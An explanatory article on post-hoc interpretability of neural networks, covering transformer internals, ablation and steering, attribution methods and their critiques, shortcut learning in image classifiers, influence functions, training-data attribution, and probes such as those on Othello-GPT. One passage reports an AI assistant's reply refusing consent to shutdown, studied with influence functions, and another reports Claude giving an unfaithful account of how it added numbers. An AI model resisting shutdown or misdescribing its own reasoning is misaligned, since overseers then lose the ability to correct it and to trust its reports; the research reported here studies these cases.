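# Explaining large neural networks after training: the methods, what they have found, and why they work

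## What does it mean to explain a neural network after it has been trained?

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these weights, often billions of them, by adjusting them until the outputs are good. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that developers only need to design this procedure, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

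In post-hoc explanation, researchers try to explain how a finished network reaches its outputs, without changing how it is built or trained. The outputs alone are a poor guide to how it does this. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. A high score on a test set of such photographs would not have revealed this.

### From text to a prediction

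Most recent work concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. Suppose a transformer language model receives the text "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. From there on, the model keeps one running list of numbers, or vector, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. It has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

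The residual stream passes through a stack of layers; GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 96. Each layer contains a set of attention heads followed by a block of neurons. Both read the current vector h and add something to it:

h′ = h + (outputs of the attention heads)

h″ = h′ + (output of the neurons)

Attention heads move information between token positions. At position i, a head assigns a weight A(i,j) to each position j up to and including i, depending on how well the vectors at the two positions match. The weights add up to 1. The head then adds the sum over j of A(i,j) · W·h(j) to the vector at i, where h(j) is the vector at position j and W is a matrix that stays fixed after training. Elhage and colleagues stress that where the head takes information from, which A determines, is separable from what it copies, which W determines. In the example, a head at the last position could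 put most of its weight on "Dallas" and copy part of the information in the vector there.

Neurons work on one position at a time. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each neuron as a pair of weight vectors, k and v. The neuron computes a single number, its activation a = σ(h·k), where σ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. It then adds a·v to the residual stream. Researchers also use "activation" for any list of numbers that a network computes at some internal point for a given input, including the residual stream itself.

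After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The model turns the logits into probabilities by the rule p(i) = exp(z(i)) / Σ exp(z(j)), where z(i) is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the model works well, "Austin" gets one of the highest probabilities.

Every part adds its output to the same vector, so the final vector is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers. For a fixed input, ignoring a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the logit of "Austin" is therefore the sum of a separate contribution from each part. Elhage and colleagues began with the simplest case, a transformer with no layers. It can only predict the next token from the current one, using patterns such as "Obama" often following "Barack". Larger models keep this direct path and add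 the contributions of all their heads and neurons to it.

### What training asks for

A language model first learns to predict text. At each position, the training procedure computes the loss −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The procedure then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, and repeats this over a very large amount of text. Further training, usually with a reward for good answers, turns the predictor into an assistant.

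Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Neither the loss nor the reward includes a term for how easy the network is to understand. Two networks that give the same probabilities have the same prediction loss, even if one is much harder to understand. Developers often add a penalty on large weights, but they do this to help the network handle new inputs.

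Researchers usually study one of a handful of networks. InceptionV1 is an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. GPT-2 is a language model whose weights OpenAI released in 2019, and its smallest version runs on an ordinary computer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes TransformerLens, a widely used software library that lets researchers store, remove or replace the activations of GPT-2 and similar models while they run. Claude is Anthropic's commercial model family, and Anthropic's own staff do most of the studies of its internals. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go from the results of games against itself. InceptionV1 and AlphaZero have no tokens or attention heads, but they have layers, neurons, weights and activations, so much of the same vocabulary applies to them.

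The alternative to explaining such networks afterwards is to build readable ones from the start. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a chain of yes-or-no questions, is a simple example. A concept bottleneck model is a neural network built to compute its answer from concepts that people have named in advance, such as the signs of arthritis a radiologist would look for on an X-ray. Sharkey and colleagues suspect that training for performance alone and interpreting later may not be the best way to get a network that is both capable and readable. But claims that a network is readable by design are also open to doubt. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, recall that researchers once treated attention weights as a built-in explanation, until later experiments cast doubt on them. They advise applying the same tests to a network that supposedly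 explains itself as to any post-hoc explanation.

### Three questions about one answer

To ask why the model answered "Austin" is to ask at least three things.

One kind of explanation identifies what the output depended on. If replacing "Dallas" in a prompt with the name of another city changes the answer, the answer depended on that word. Attribution methods score how much each word or pixel of the input contributed to the output, and some score the training examples instead.

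An explanation can also describe what the network represents. Although the word "Texas" does not occur in the prompt, the activations may contain a pattern that is present whenever a text concerns Texas. A property represented this way is called a feature. Researchers can often describe its pattern as a direction, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present.

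Another question is what steps the network took to compute the answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could have memorised the answer to the whole question. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that replacing the pattern for Texas inside Claude with the pattern for California changed the output from "Austin" to "Sacramento", which is hard to explain if Claude had memorised the answer. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out such steps.

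Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. Sawant and Krejčí note that a map of influential words does not show the computation between input and output, and that a classifier that detects "Texas" in the activations does not show whether the network uses that information.

Researchers also took up these questions one after another. Hinton found readable features in the neurons of a small network in 1986, but the modern work began when large image classifiers started to succeed. Around 2014 researchers drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a classification. According to Barez and colleagues, a large literature on probes grew up between 2016 and 2019. Probes are small classifiers that read properties such as parts of speech from a network's activations. In 2020 the circuits work on InceptionV1 described the steps by which simple features combine into complicated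 ones. A year later Elhage and colleagues extended this work to transformers, but only to models with at most two layers and no neurons. By mid-2024 researchers were using a technique called the sparse autoencoder to extract features from models with billions of weights. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model in commercial use. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which finds, for each word in the vocabulary, the activation pattern that makes Claude more likely to produce that word later.

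### Changing the network while it runs

An artificial network has one great advantage over a brain as an object of study. Researchers can record every activation and can overwrite any of them in the middle of a computation. Three interventions recur in nearly all the work. In each, h is the activation that the researcher changes, and the rest of the network runs on as usual:

- Ablation: h becomes 0, or h becomes its average over many inputs. This removes whatever was specific to the present input.
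- Patching: h(x) becomes h(x′), the activation at the same place when the network processes a different input x′.
- Steering: h becomes h + αv, where v is a direction and the number α sets how hard to push.

To measure the effect, the researcher picks a number that represents the behaviour, such as the logit of "Austin", and subtracts its value in the normal run from its value in the altered run.

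Each intervention has its own weakness. An ablation can put the network into a state that never arises in normal use, so the resulting behaviour may reveal little about the missing part. Replacing h with an average instead of zero reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Patching shows only what distinguishes two inputs. For example, patching from a prompt about the capital of Italy into one about the capital of France reveals the parts that switch the answer from Paris to Rome, but not the parts that make the answer a city, because both prompts share them. For steering, a common way to find v is to average the activations over prompts that show some property and subtract the average over prompts that show the opposite. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a direction is often mixed up with other properties, so steering along it has side effects.

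### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the process that led to the output.

When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, in which one adds the units and carries the 1. They found that the network had instead used two paths, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other working out its last digit, which combined to give 95. Claude's explanation was plausible but unfaithful to this computation. Anthropic suggests this is because the model learned to explain sums from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing them. The researchers' account also needs testing, since they acknowledge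 that their method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of their tools.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who could would already understand the network and not need the explanation. They also consider perfect faithfulness unattainable, because an explanation that a person can read is an approximation and will differ from what the network does on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for particular tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended purpose.

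### What counts as a success

Sharkey and colleagues consider a network understood when people can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or accomplish something practical with it. This definition leads to four tests.

An explanation should help people predict behaviour they have not yet seen. Barez and colleagues express this as the probability that a person correctly predicts the network's output with the explanation, minus the probability without it. The new inputs have to be well chosen. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model whose training text mentions no female doctors and no men with other jobs. A neuron that responds to "doctor" would behave identically on all of that text to one that responds to "male". The first would suggest that the model guesses a person's sex from their profession, which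 is a bias, while the second would suggest only that it registers that the person is a man. Researchers could tell the two apart only by testing the model on text about a female doctor or a man with another job.

An intervention should also have the effect that the explanation implies. If certain parts carry out a behaviour, ablating them should damage that behaviour and hardly change others, while ablating everything else should leave the behaviour largely intact. Explanations of real networks seldom pass all these tests cleanly, because the networks often contain several routes to the same output, and a spare route can make up for the loss of the main one.

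The result should beat a simple control, because people can find a plausible meaning for even an arbitrary direction by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. For an ablation, a fair control is to remove the same number of parts at random. For a method meant to uncover hidden information, the control may be just to ask the model. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark for such methods, scores them by how much they improve predictions of new behaviour over techniques that use only inputs and outputs. It also varies whether the models under study have learned to explain themselves faithfully, unfaithfully or not at all.

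Lastly, the explanation should give people something they can use, such as a way to fix an error or a new fact about the subject. This test is the closest to why people want explanations, but it cannot replace faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg construct a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would soon get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, even though the highlighted text played no part in producing the answers.

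## Which inputs and which training examples did an output depend on?

Attribution scores are meant to measure how different an output would have been without a particular part of the input, such as a word, or without a particular training example, such as a document. Researchers can test a single word by deleting it and running the network again. But a photograph has far too many combinations of pixels to try, and testing a training document directly requires retraining the network without it. Many attribution methods therefore use derivatives to estimate the effect of such changes.

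### From gradients to integrated gradients

Let F(x) be the score an image classifier gives the label "ship" for an image x, and let x_i be the brightness of pixel i. The partial derivative ∂F/∂x_i is the rate at which the score changes as that pixel gets slightly brighter. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the pixels, and one backward pass through the network computes it. Displaying the gradient as an image gives the simplest kind of saliency map.

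A gradient describes the effect of small changes, which may not be what people want to know. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) computed gradients for a network that plays Breakout, a video game in which a paddle keeps a ball bouncing against a wall of bricks. The largest values were around the ball rather than on it, marking where the ball would have to be to change the network's predictions most.

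The gradient can also be zero for an input that affects the output. The function f(x) = min(x, 1) rises with x until x reaches 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the output is 1. It would be 0 if x were 0, so the output depends on x, but the gradient is 0 because a small change in x makes no difference. Networks have many such flat regions. For example, when a classifier already assigns nearly all its probability to "ship", a little more evidence of a ship barely changes its output.

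Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used this example to motivate integrated gradients. Their method needs a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image or, for text, embeddings made up of zeros. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and adds up the gradients on the way:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

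In the example, with a baseline of 0, the point on the path is 2α. The derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the integral is 1/2. Multiplying by x − x′ = 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals f(2) − f(0). In general, the attributions of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points, and the user can check the result by comparing the total attribution with the difference in output.

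Sundararajan and colleagues found mistakes this way. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a certain protein, several atoms received identical attributions although they had different neighbours. This led them to a flaw in the architecture, which failed to combine information about atoms with information about the bonds between them. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, the name "charles" counted towards a yes-or-no answer. Other researchers have since applied the same arithmetic to features inside a network instead of its inputs.

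### Shapley values

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), takes its rule for dividing credit from game theory. Suppose that the features of an input become known one at a time, in random order, and that each gets credit for the change in output when it arrives. Its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

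Here n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i. Shapley values also add up to the total change in output.

The two methods can disagree even about simple functions. For min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit, because x₁ is the smaller input along the straight path from the baseline. A Shapley calculation gives each input 1/2, because whichever input is changed from its baseline value second raises the output from 0 to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

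An exact Shapley calculation is infeasible for large inputs, since the pixels of a 100 by 100 image have 10,000! orders, so SHAP software takes samples or uses the structure of the model. It also has to fill in the features that are not yet known, typically with values from other examples, and the resulting mixtures may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

Several researchers have tried to show that one method is the only reasonable choice. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind that treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove new versions from different assumptions. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026)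 points out that every such proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. Users of integrated gradients must also still choose a baseline. With a black baseline, x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so a black pixel gets no credit even if it belongs to the object the network recognised.

### Finding shortcuts in images

Attribution has been most useful for discovering that a model gives right answers for the wrong reasons. The best-known example is a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a deep neural network with a Fisher-vector model, an older kind of classifier that applies a linear rule to statistics summarising small patches of an image. They tested both on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. The two were about equally good at recognising horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the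 network and 80.5% for the Fisher-vector model.

The researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through a model and divides it at each step among the inputs to that step. The network's heat maps centred on the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector model's centred on the lower left corner of the image, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the Fisher-vector model no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the Fisher-vector model classified the car as a horse.

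So the horse case concerns a different type of model, although people often cite it as a warning about neural networks. The neural network also had a shortcut, which was harder to find. It accepted only square images, so the software padded the edges of each photograph. The padding around aeroplanes was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Inspecting heat maps by eye for all 20 categories had not revealed this. The researchers found it by having a computer group the heat maps by similarity, which showed that the network recognised aeroplanes in several distinct ways. Changing the padding strongly affected the output.

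The second case is closer to medical practice. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks of the same design on the same kind of data. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays, many of them cropped from scientific publications, and the negative ones from a collection of 112,120 from one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The networks did well on new images from these sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain.

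To find out why, the researchers used expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines. Their baselines were X-rays of patients without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the corners of the image, arrows, and the letters that radiographers place on an X-ray to mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers swapped these letters between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four swaps had a larger effect on the negative image, and none did on the positive one. Moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners of an image, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, also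 raised the predicted odds.

The researchers found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam just as well in images from other hospitals, so testing a model at another hospital might not expose a shortcut based on either. They estimate that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

These were the researchers' own reconstructions, because the original groups had usually published instructions rather than trained networks. To allow for this, they built and audited hundreds of variants, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* has since confirmed that such data contain shortcuts, using an independent method based on classifiers that respond to a single irrelevant property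 of an image. These classifiers could tell positive from negative X-rays by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

### Do saliency maps describe the network?

In both cases the researchers edited images to confirm what the maps suggested. Many users of saliency maps do not run such a test, and three lines of criticism concern how much a map can show without one.

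In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working backwards. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that reflects its learning ought to change. Maps from plain gradients did change, but guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back, produced nearly the same picture after the upper layers were randomized. It shows the outlines of objects, much like a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network. The object's shape also remained visible in maps from integrated gradients.

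Sundararajan and Taly replied the same year that, for integrated gradients, the resemblance came from the analysis. Adebayo and colleagues had ignored whether attributions were positive or negative, and had counted pixels whose attribution was zero only because they matched the baseline. With both corrected, the attributions of the trained and randomised networks were uncorrelated. This seems a good defence of the attribution values but a weaker one of the maps people look at. A doctor or engineer sees an outline whether the network is trained or randomised, and may take it as a sign that the network works properly. The randomisation test has since become a standard control, and researchers have applied a version of it to sparse autoencoders.

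Another way to test a map is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and measure how far the network's score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted this test because the score might fall simply because the network wasn't trained on images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore deleted the pixels from every training and test image and trained a new network on the result. If the pixels mattered, the new network should do much worse. On the ImageNet collection of photographs, a network trained this way still reached about 64% accuracy with 90% of the pixels deleted at random, compared with 77% on intact images. Deleting the pixels ranked highest by gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation lowered accuracy no more than deleting pixels at random. Some methods that combine many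 maps of slightly noisy images did considerably better.

The result is less damning for the map because the retrained network is not the one the map was meant to explain. If researchers removed the copyright tags from all the horse photographs and retrained the Fisher-vector model, it might learn to use hurdles and riders instead and lose little accuracy, but that would not show that the first model had ignored the tag. Rong and colleagues (2022) also found that the shape of the deleted region can reveal what was in the picture. Removal and retraining measures where an image contains information about its category, which overlaps with but can differ from the information a given network uses.

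The most general objection is a mathematical result about methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, as integrated gradients and SHAP do. Linearity means that the attributions for a sum of two functions are the sums of their separate attributions. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, conclusions drawn from such attributions about how the output responds to changes in the input can be no better than random guesses.

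An example with one input shows why. Let f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x², with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Both functions go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires both attributions to be 1. But at the input, f has a slope of 1 and g has a slope of 3 − 4 = −1. Inferring from the positive attribution that a slightly higher x would raise the output is therefore correct for f but wrong for g. If x were an applicant's income and g(x) a credit score, earning slightly more would lower the score. The plain gradient, which failed on min(x, 1), gives the correct direction for both functions.

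The theorems show that these methods can fail, but not how often they fail on networks that people actually train. The attribution itself was correct for both functions, since going from 0 to 1 did raise the output by 1. The mistake is using that attribution, which describes the difference from a baseline, to answer a question about small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on inputs that differ in the relevant way, which can work better than a complicated attribution method.

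In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) address a related problem by changing the training. They trained a language model to fill in masked tokens, so removing a word by masking it gives the model a kind of input it was trained on. However, this is not post-hoc explanation, and it cannot help with networks that already exist.

Despite the criticism, attribution is still useful for searching. A map can direct a developer to a corner of the image that no one would have thought to check, and editing that corner can then establish whether it matters. Grouping thousands of maps can reveal patterns in a model's behavior that no single map shows. Completeness is also useful when the size of a contribution matters, provided that the baseline suits the purpose. Showing a patient or a loan applicant a single map as the reason for a decision is much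 harder to defend.

### Influence functions

The same kind of calculation can estimate what a network owes to a particular training example. The method comes from statistics, where Hampel introduced influence functions in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. Suppose that training has found the weights θ that minimise the average loss L over N examples. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that the quantity to minimise becomes

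(1/N) Σ L(z_i, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

The best weights shift slightly. For a small ε, the rate at which they shift is

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ) describes how the loss on the example changes with each weight. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how steeply the loss curves as the weights move away from their best values. To find the effect on some output f, such as the logit of "Austin", one multiplies by the gradient of f:

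change in f ≈ −ε ∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Removing an example from the training data corresponds to ε = −1/N.

The mean of four numbers is a model small enough to check the formula by hand. The mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10 is 4, which is the value of θ that minimises the average of ½(z − θ)² over the four numbers z. The gradient for the number 10 is θ − z = −6, and the Hessian is 1. The formula gives dθ/dε = 6, so with ε = −1/4 it predicts that removing the 10 will change the mean by −1.5. The true change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2. The estimate is too small because it uses the curvature from all four numbers. The remaining three contribute 3/4 of that curvature, and dividing −1.5 by 3/4 gives the correct −2. With a million numbers, this error would be negligible.

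Other difficulties are more serious in neural networks. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different sets of weights may fit the data equally well, so the "best weights" in the formula do not exist or are not unique. The Hessian of a model with 52 billion weights also has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert.

### Influence in large language models

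Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation possible for models of this size with an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each layer separately and builds the layer's part of the Hessian from two small matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full matrix would have 10¹² entries, while the two small matrices have a million each. The researchers also computed the product of H⁻¹ and the gradient of the output only once for each output they studied, then compared the result with the gradient of each training passage.

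One test case was a reply in which an AI assistant said it did not consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential training passages only shared short strings of tokens with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". In the model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage came from a science fiction story in which a ship's computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and another described a man struggling to survive in a desert. Larger models also showed this kind of abstract match for mathematics, programming and passages in other languages. Influence was usually spread over many passages, so the model was not simply reciting them.

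They also found that a training passage had a noticeable influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. Reversing the order made the influence almost vanish. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) found by direct experiment that models fine-tuned on sentences of the form "A is B" failed to answer questions that required "B is A". This agreement is some of the better evidence that the influence scores reflected something real about the models.

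The study could not show that removing the passages would have changed the replies. Grosse and colleagues tested their approximation against a related quantity that is easier to define for a network that has not finished training. This quantity is the change in the weights when the network is trained further on the example while its other outputs and its weights are kept close to what they were. They left open how well it matches the effect of retraining from scratch without the example. They searched only a fraction of the training text, and they studied the models before fine-tuning, although the replies came from a fine-tuned assistant. They also left out the weights of the attention heads. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) examined this omission in a very small language model. The attention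 weights made up 25% of the weights in the analysis but contributed only 14.5% of the total influence, which suggests that leaving them out was acceptable.

### Tracing outputs to training data since 2023

Some newer methods avoid the Hessian. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the question by asking how training the model on its own output would change its loss on the training data. They adjust the model to make a given output more likely, and separately to make it less likely, then measure which training passages become easier or harder for the model to predict.

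Researchers still dispute whether any of these scores predict what happens when someone changes the training data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that in language models, influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effects of removing examples or giving them more weight.

Yu, Wang and colleagues found one reason in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026). They fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion weights on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns a certain value. Only the documents that stated a fact could have taught it to the model, so the correct attribution was known. They then used each method to rank the training documents for a question about the fact, and counted how many of the N documents that stated it were among the top N.

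With one document per fact, TRAK, a widely used gradient method, found about 90% of the documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%, while EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the question reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25, a search formula from the 1990s that only counts matching words, did well throughout. Each invented function had a unique name, which gave BM25 an advantage, but the text still contained evidence that the gradient methods missed.

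The cause resembles the flat part of min(x, 1). These methods use the gradient of the training loss −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. Yu and colleagues compare it with the log-odds loss −log[p/(1 − p)]:

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) · ∇(−log[p/(1 − p)])

If the model has learned a fact well enough to give the right token a probability of 0.99, the factor 1 − p multiplies that token's gradient by 0.01. The tokens that state the fact then contribute very little, and averaging over the whole document dilutes their contribution further. Switching to the log-odds loss and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each document raised the success rate of the simplest gradient method from 1% to 100% in one of the harder settings. Across six methods, the average gain was between 35 and 72 percentage points.

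Yu and colleagues also ran the test that Grosse and colleagues could not. On an older benchmark of real facts, they removed the documents that each method ranked highest and trained the model again. Removing the documents chosen by TRAK lowered the model's accuracy by 8% with TRAK's usual loss and by 40% with the log-odds loss. For EK-FAC, the two changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. So the best current methods find training data that matter, at least for short factual answers in models small enough to train repeatedly. The experiments covered only single-token answers, and Yu and colleagues urge caution in using document scores to settle copyright claims or pay people for their data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) adds that a party to such a dispute could pick whichever method gives the answer it wants, and that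 results from a single type of method may be incomplete.

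## What information do a network's activations hold, and does the network use it?

If a small classifier, called a probe, can predict from a network's activations whether new statements are true, the activations hold information about truth. But the network may never use this information, or the probe may have computed the answer itself.

### How to train a linear probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, looked for truth in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with 32 layers. They ran the model on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." and stored the residual stream at the full stop, where attention heads can already have gathered information from the whole sentence. At each layer this gave a vector h of 4,096 numbers per sentence, which they labelled true or false. A linear probe has a weight vector w and a constant b,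 and fitting it means choosing them so that

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

comes as close as possible to 1 for the true statements and 0 for the false ones. (Poulis and colleagues subtracted the average activation from every vector, which let them leave out b.) The fitted w is a candidate for the direction that represents truth.

They then tested the probe on sentences it had not seen. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation and 0 for a probe that ranks every pair wrongly. For a numerical property such as latitude, researchers drop σ and usually report R², the share of the variation in the property that the probe's predictions account for.

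From layer 4 onwards, the probe was almost perfect on new sentences of the kind it was trained on, which is an easy test. On negated sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means it systematically scored false statements above true ones. In these layers it had probably found something like whether a city and a country belong together, which matches the truth of a sentence only when the sentence isn't negated. In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same simple sentences worked on both simple and negated ones. The truth of equations such as (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 became readable only at much later layers.

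Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use a simpler probe that needs no fitting. Its direction θ is the difference between two average activations μ, which is also a common way to find a direction for steering:

θ = μ(true) − μ(false)

The two methods can be equally accurate and still find different directions. In a simple example, each activation has two numbers. Truth adds (1, 0), falsehood adds (−1, 0), and an unrelated property adds either (½, ½) or (−½, −½). True statements lie at (1½, ½) and (½, −½), and false ones at (−½, ½) and (−1½, −½). The difference of the averages is (2, 0), which points along the direction for truth. Logistic regression, the fitting method described above, ends up with the direction (1, −1) if it runs long enough, because the unrelated property cancels out along that direction and the gap between the two groups is widest. Both probes classify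 all four points correctly, but adding (1, −1) to an activation would change the unrelated property along with the truth value.

### A board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change to the player's colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of moves from 20 million random legal games. Each move was an arbitrary token, and the training data contained no board, colours or rules. The trained network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. A network trained without any of the games that start with one of the four possible opening moves still had an error rate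 of only 0.02%, which shows that the network had not simply memorised games.

To test whether the network represented the board, the researchers trained a probe for each square to tell whether it was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong at every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% on a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong. The same kind of probe got at least 25% wrong on the random network, so its success depended on what Othello-GPT had learned. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board in a nonlinear form.

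*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes had done poorly because the squares were labelled by colour. Let m be 1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let s be 1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. If 1 stands for black and −1 for white, the disc's colour is m·s. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, and no weighted sum of m and s always equals their product. When Nanda and colleagues relabelled the squares as "mine", "yours" and "empty", the accuracy of linear probes rose from about 75% to 99.6%. These categories are useful to the network because they make the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

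Both groups also edited the network's representation of the board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output for one square changed, then let the network continue. They compared the N legal moves on the altered board with the network's top N predictions, counting both missing and illegal moves as errors. The network averaged 0.12 errors per board with the edit and 2.68 without it. On boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, it averaged 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. Nanda and colleagues only needed to add the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream, which reduced the average from 2.72 errors to 0.10. The network's moves therefore depend on its representation of the board, even for boards unlike any in training.

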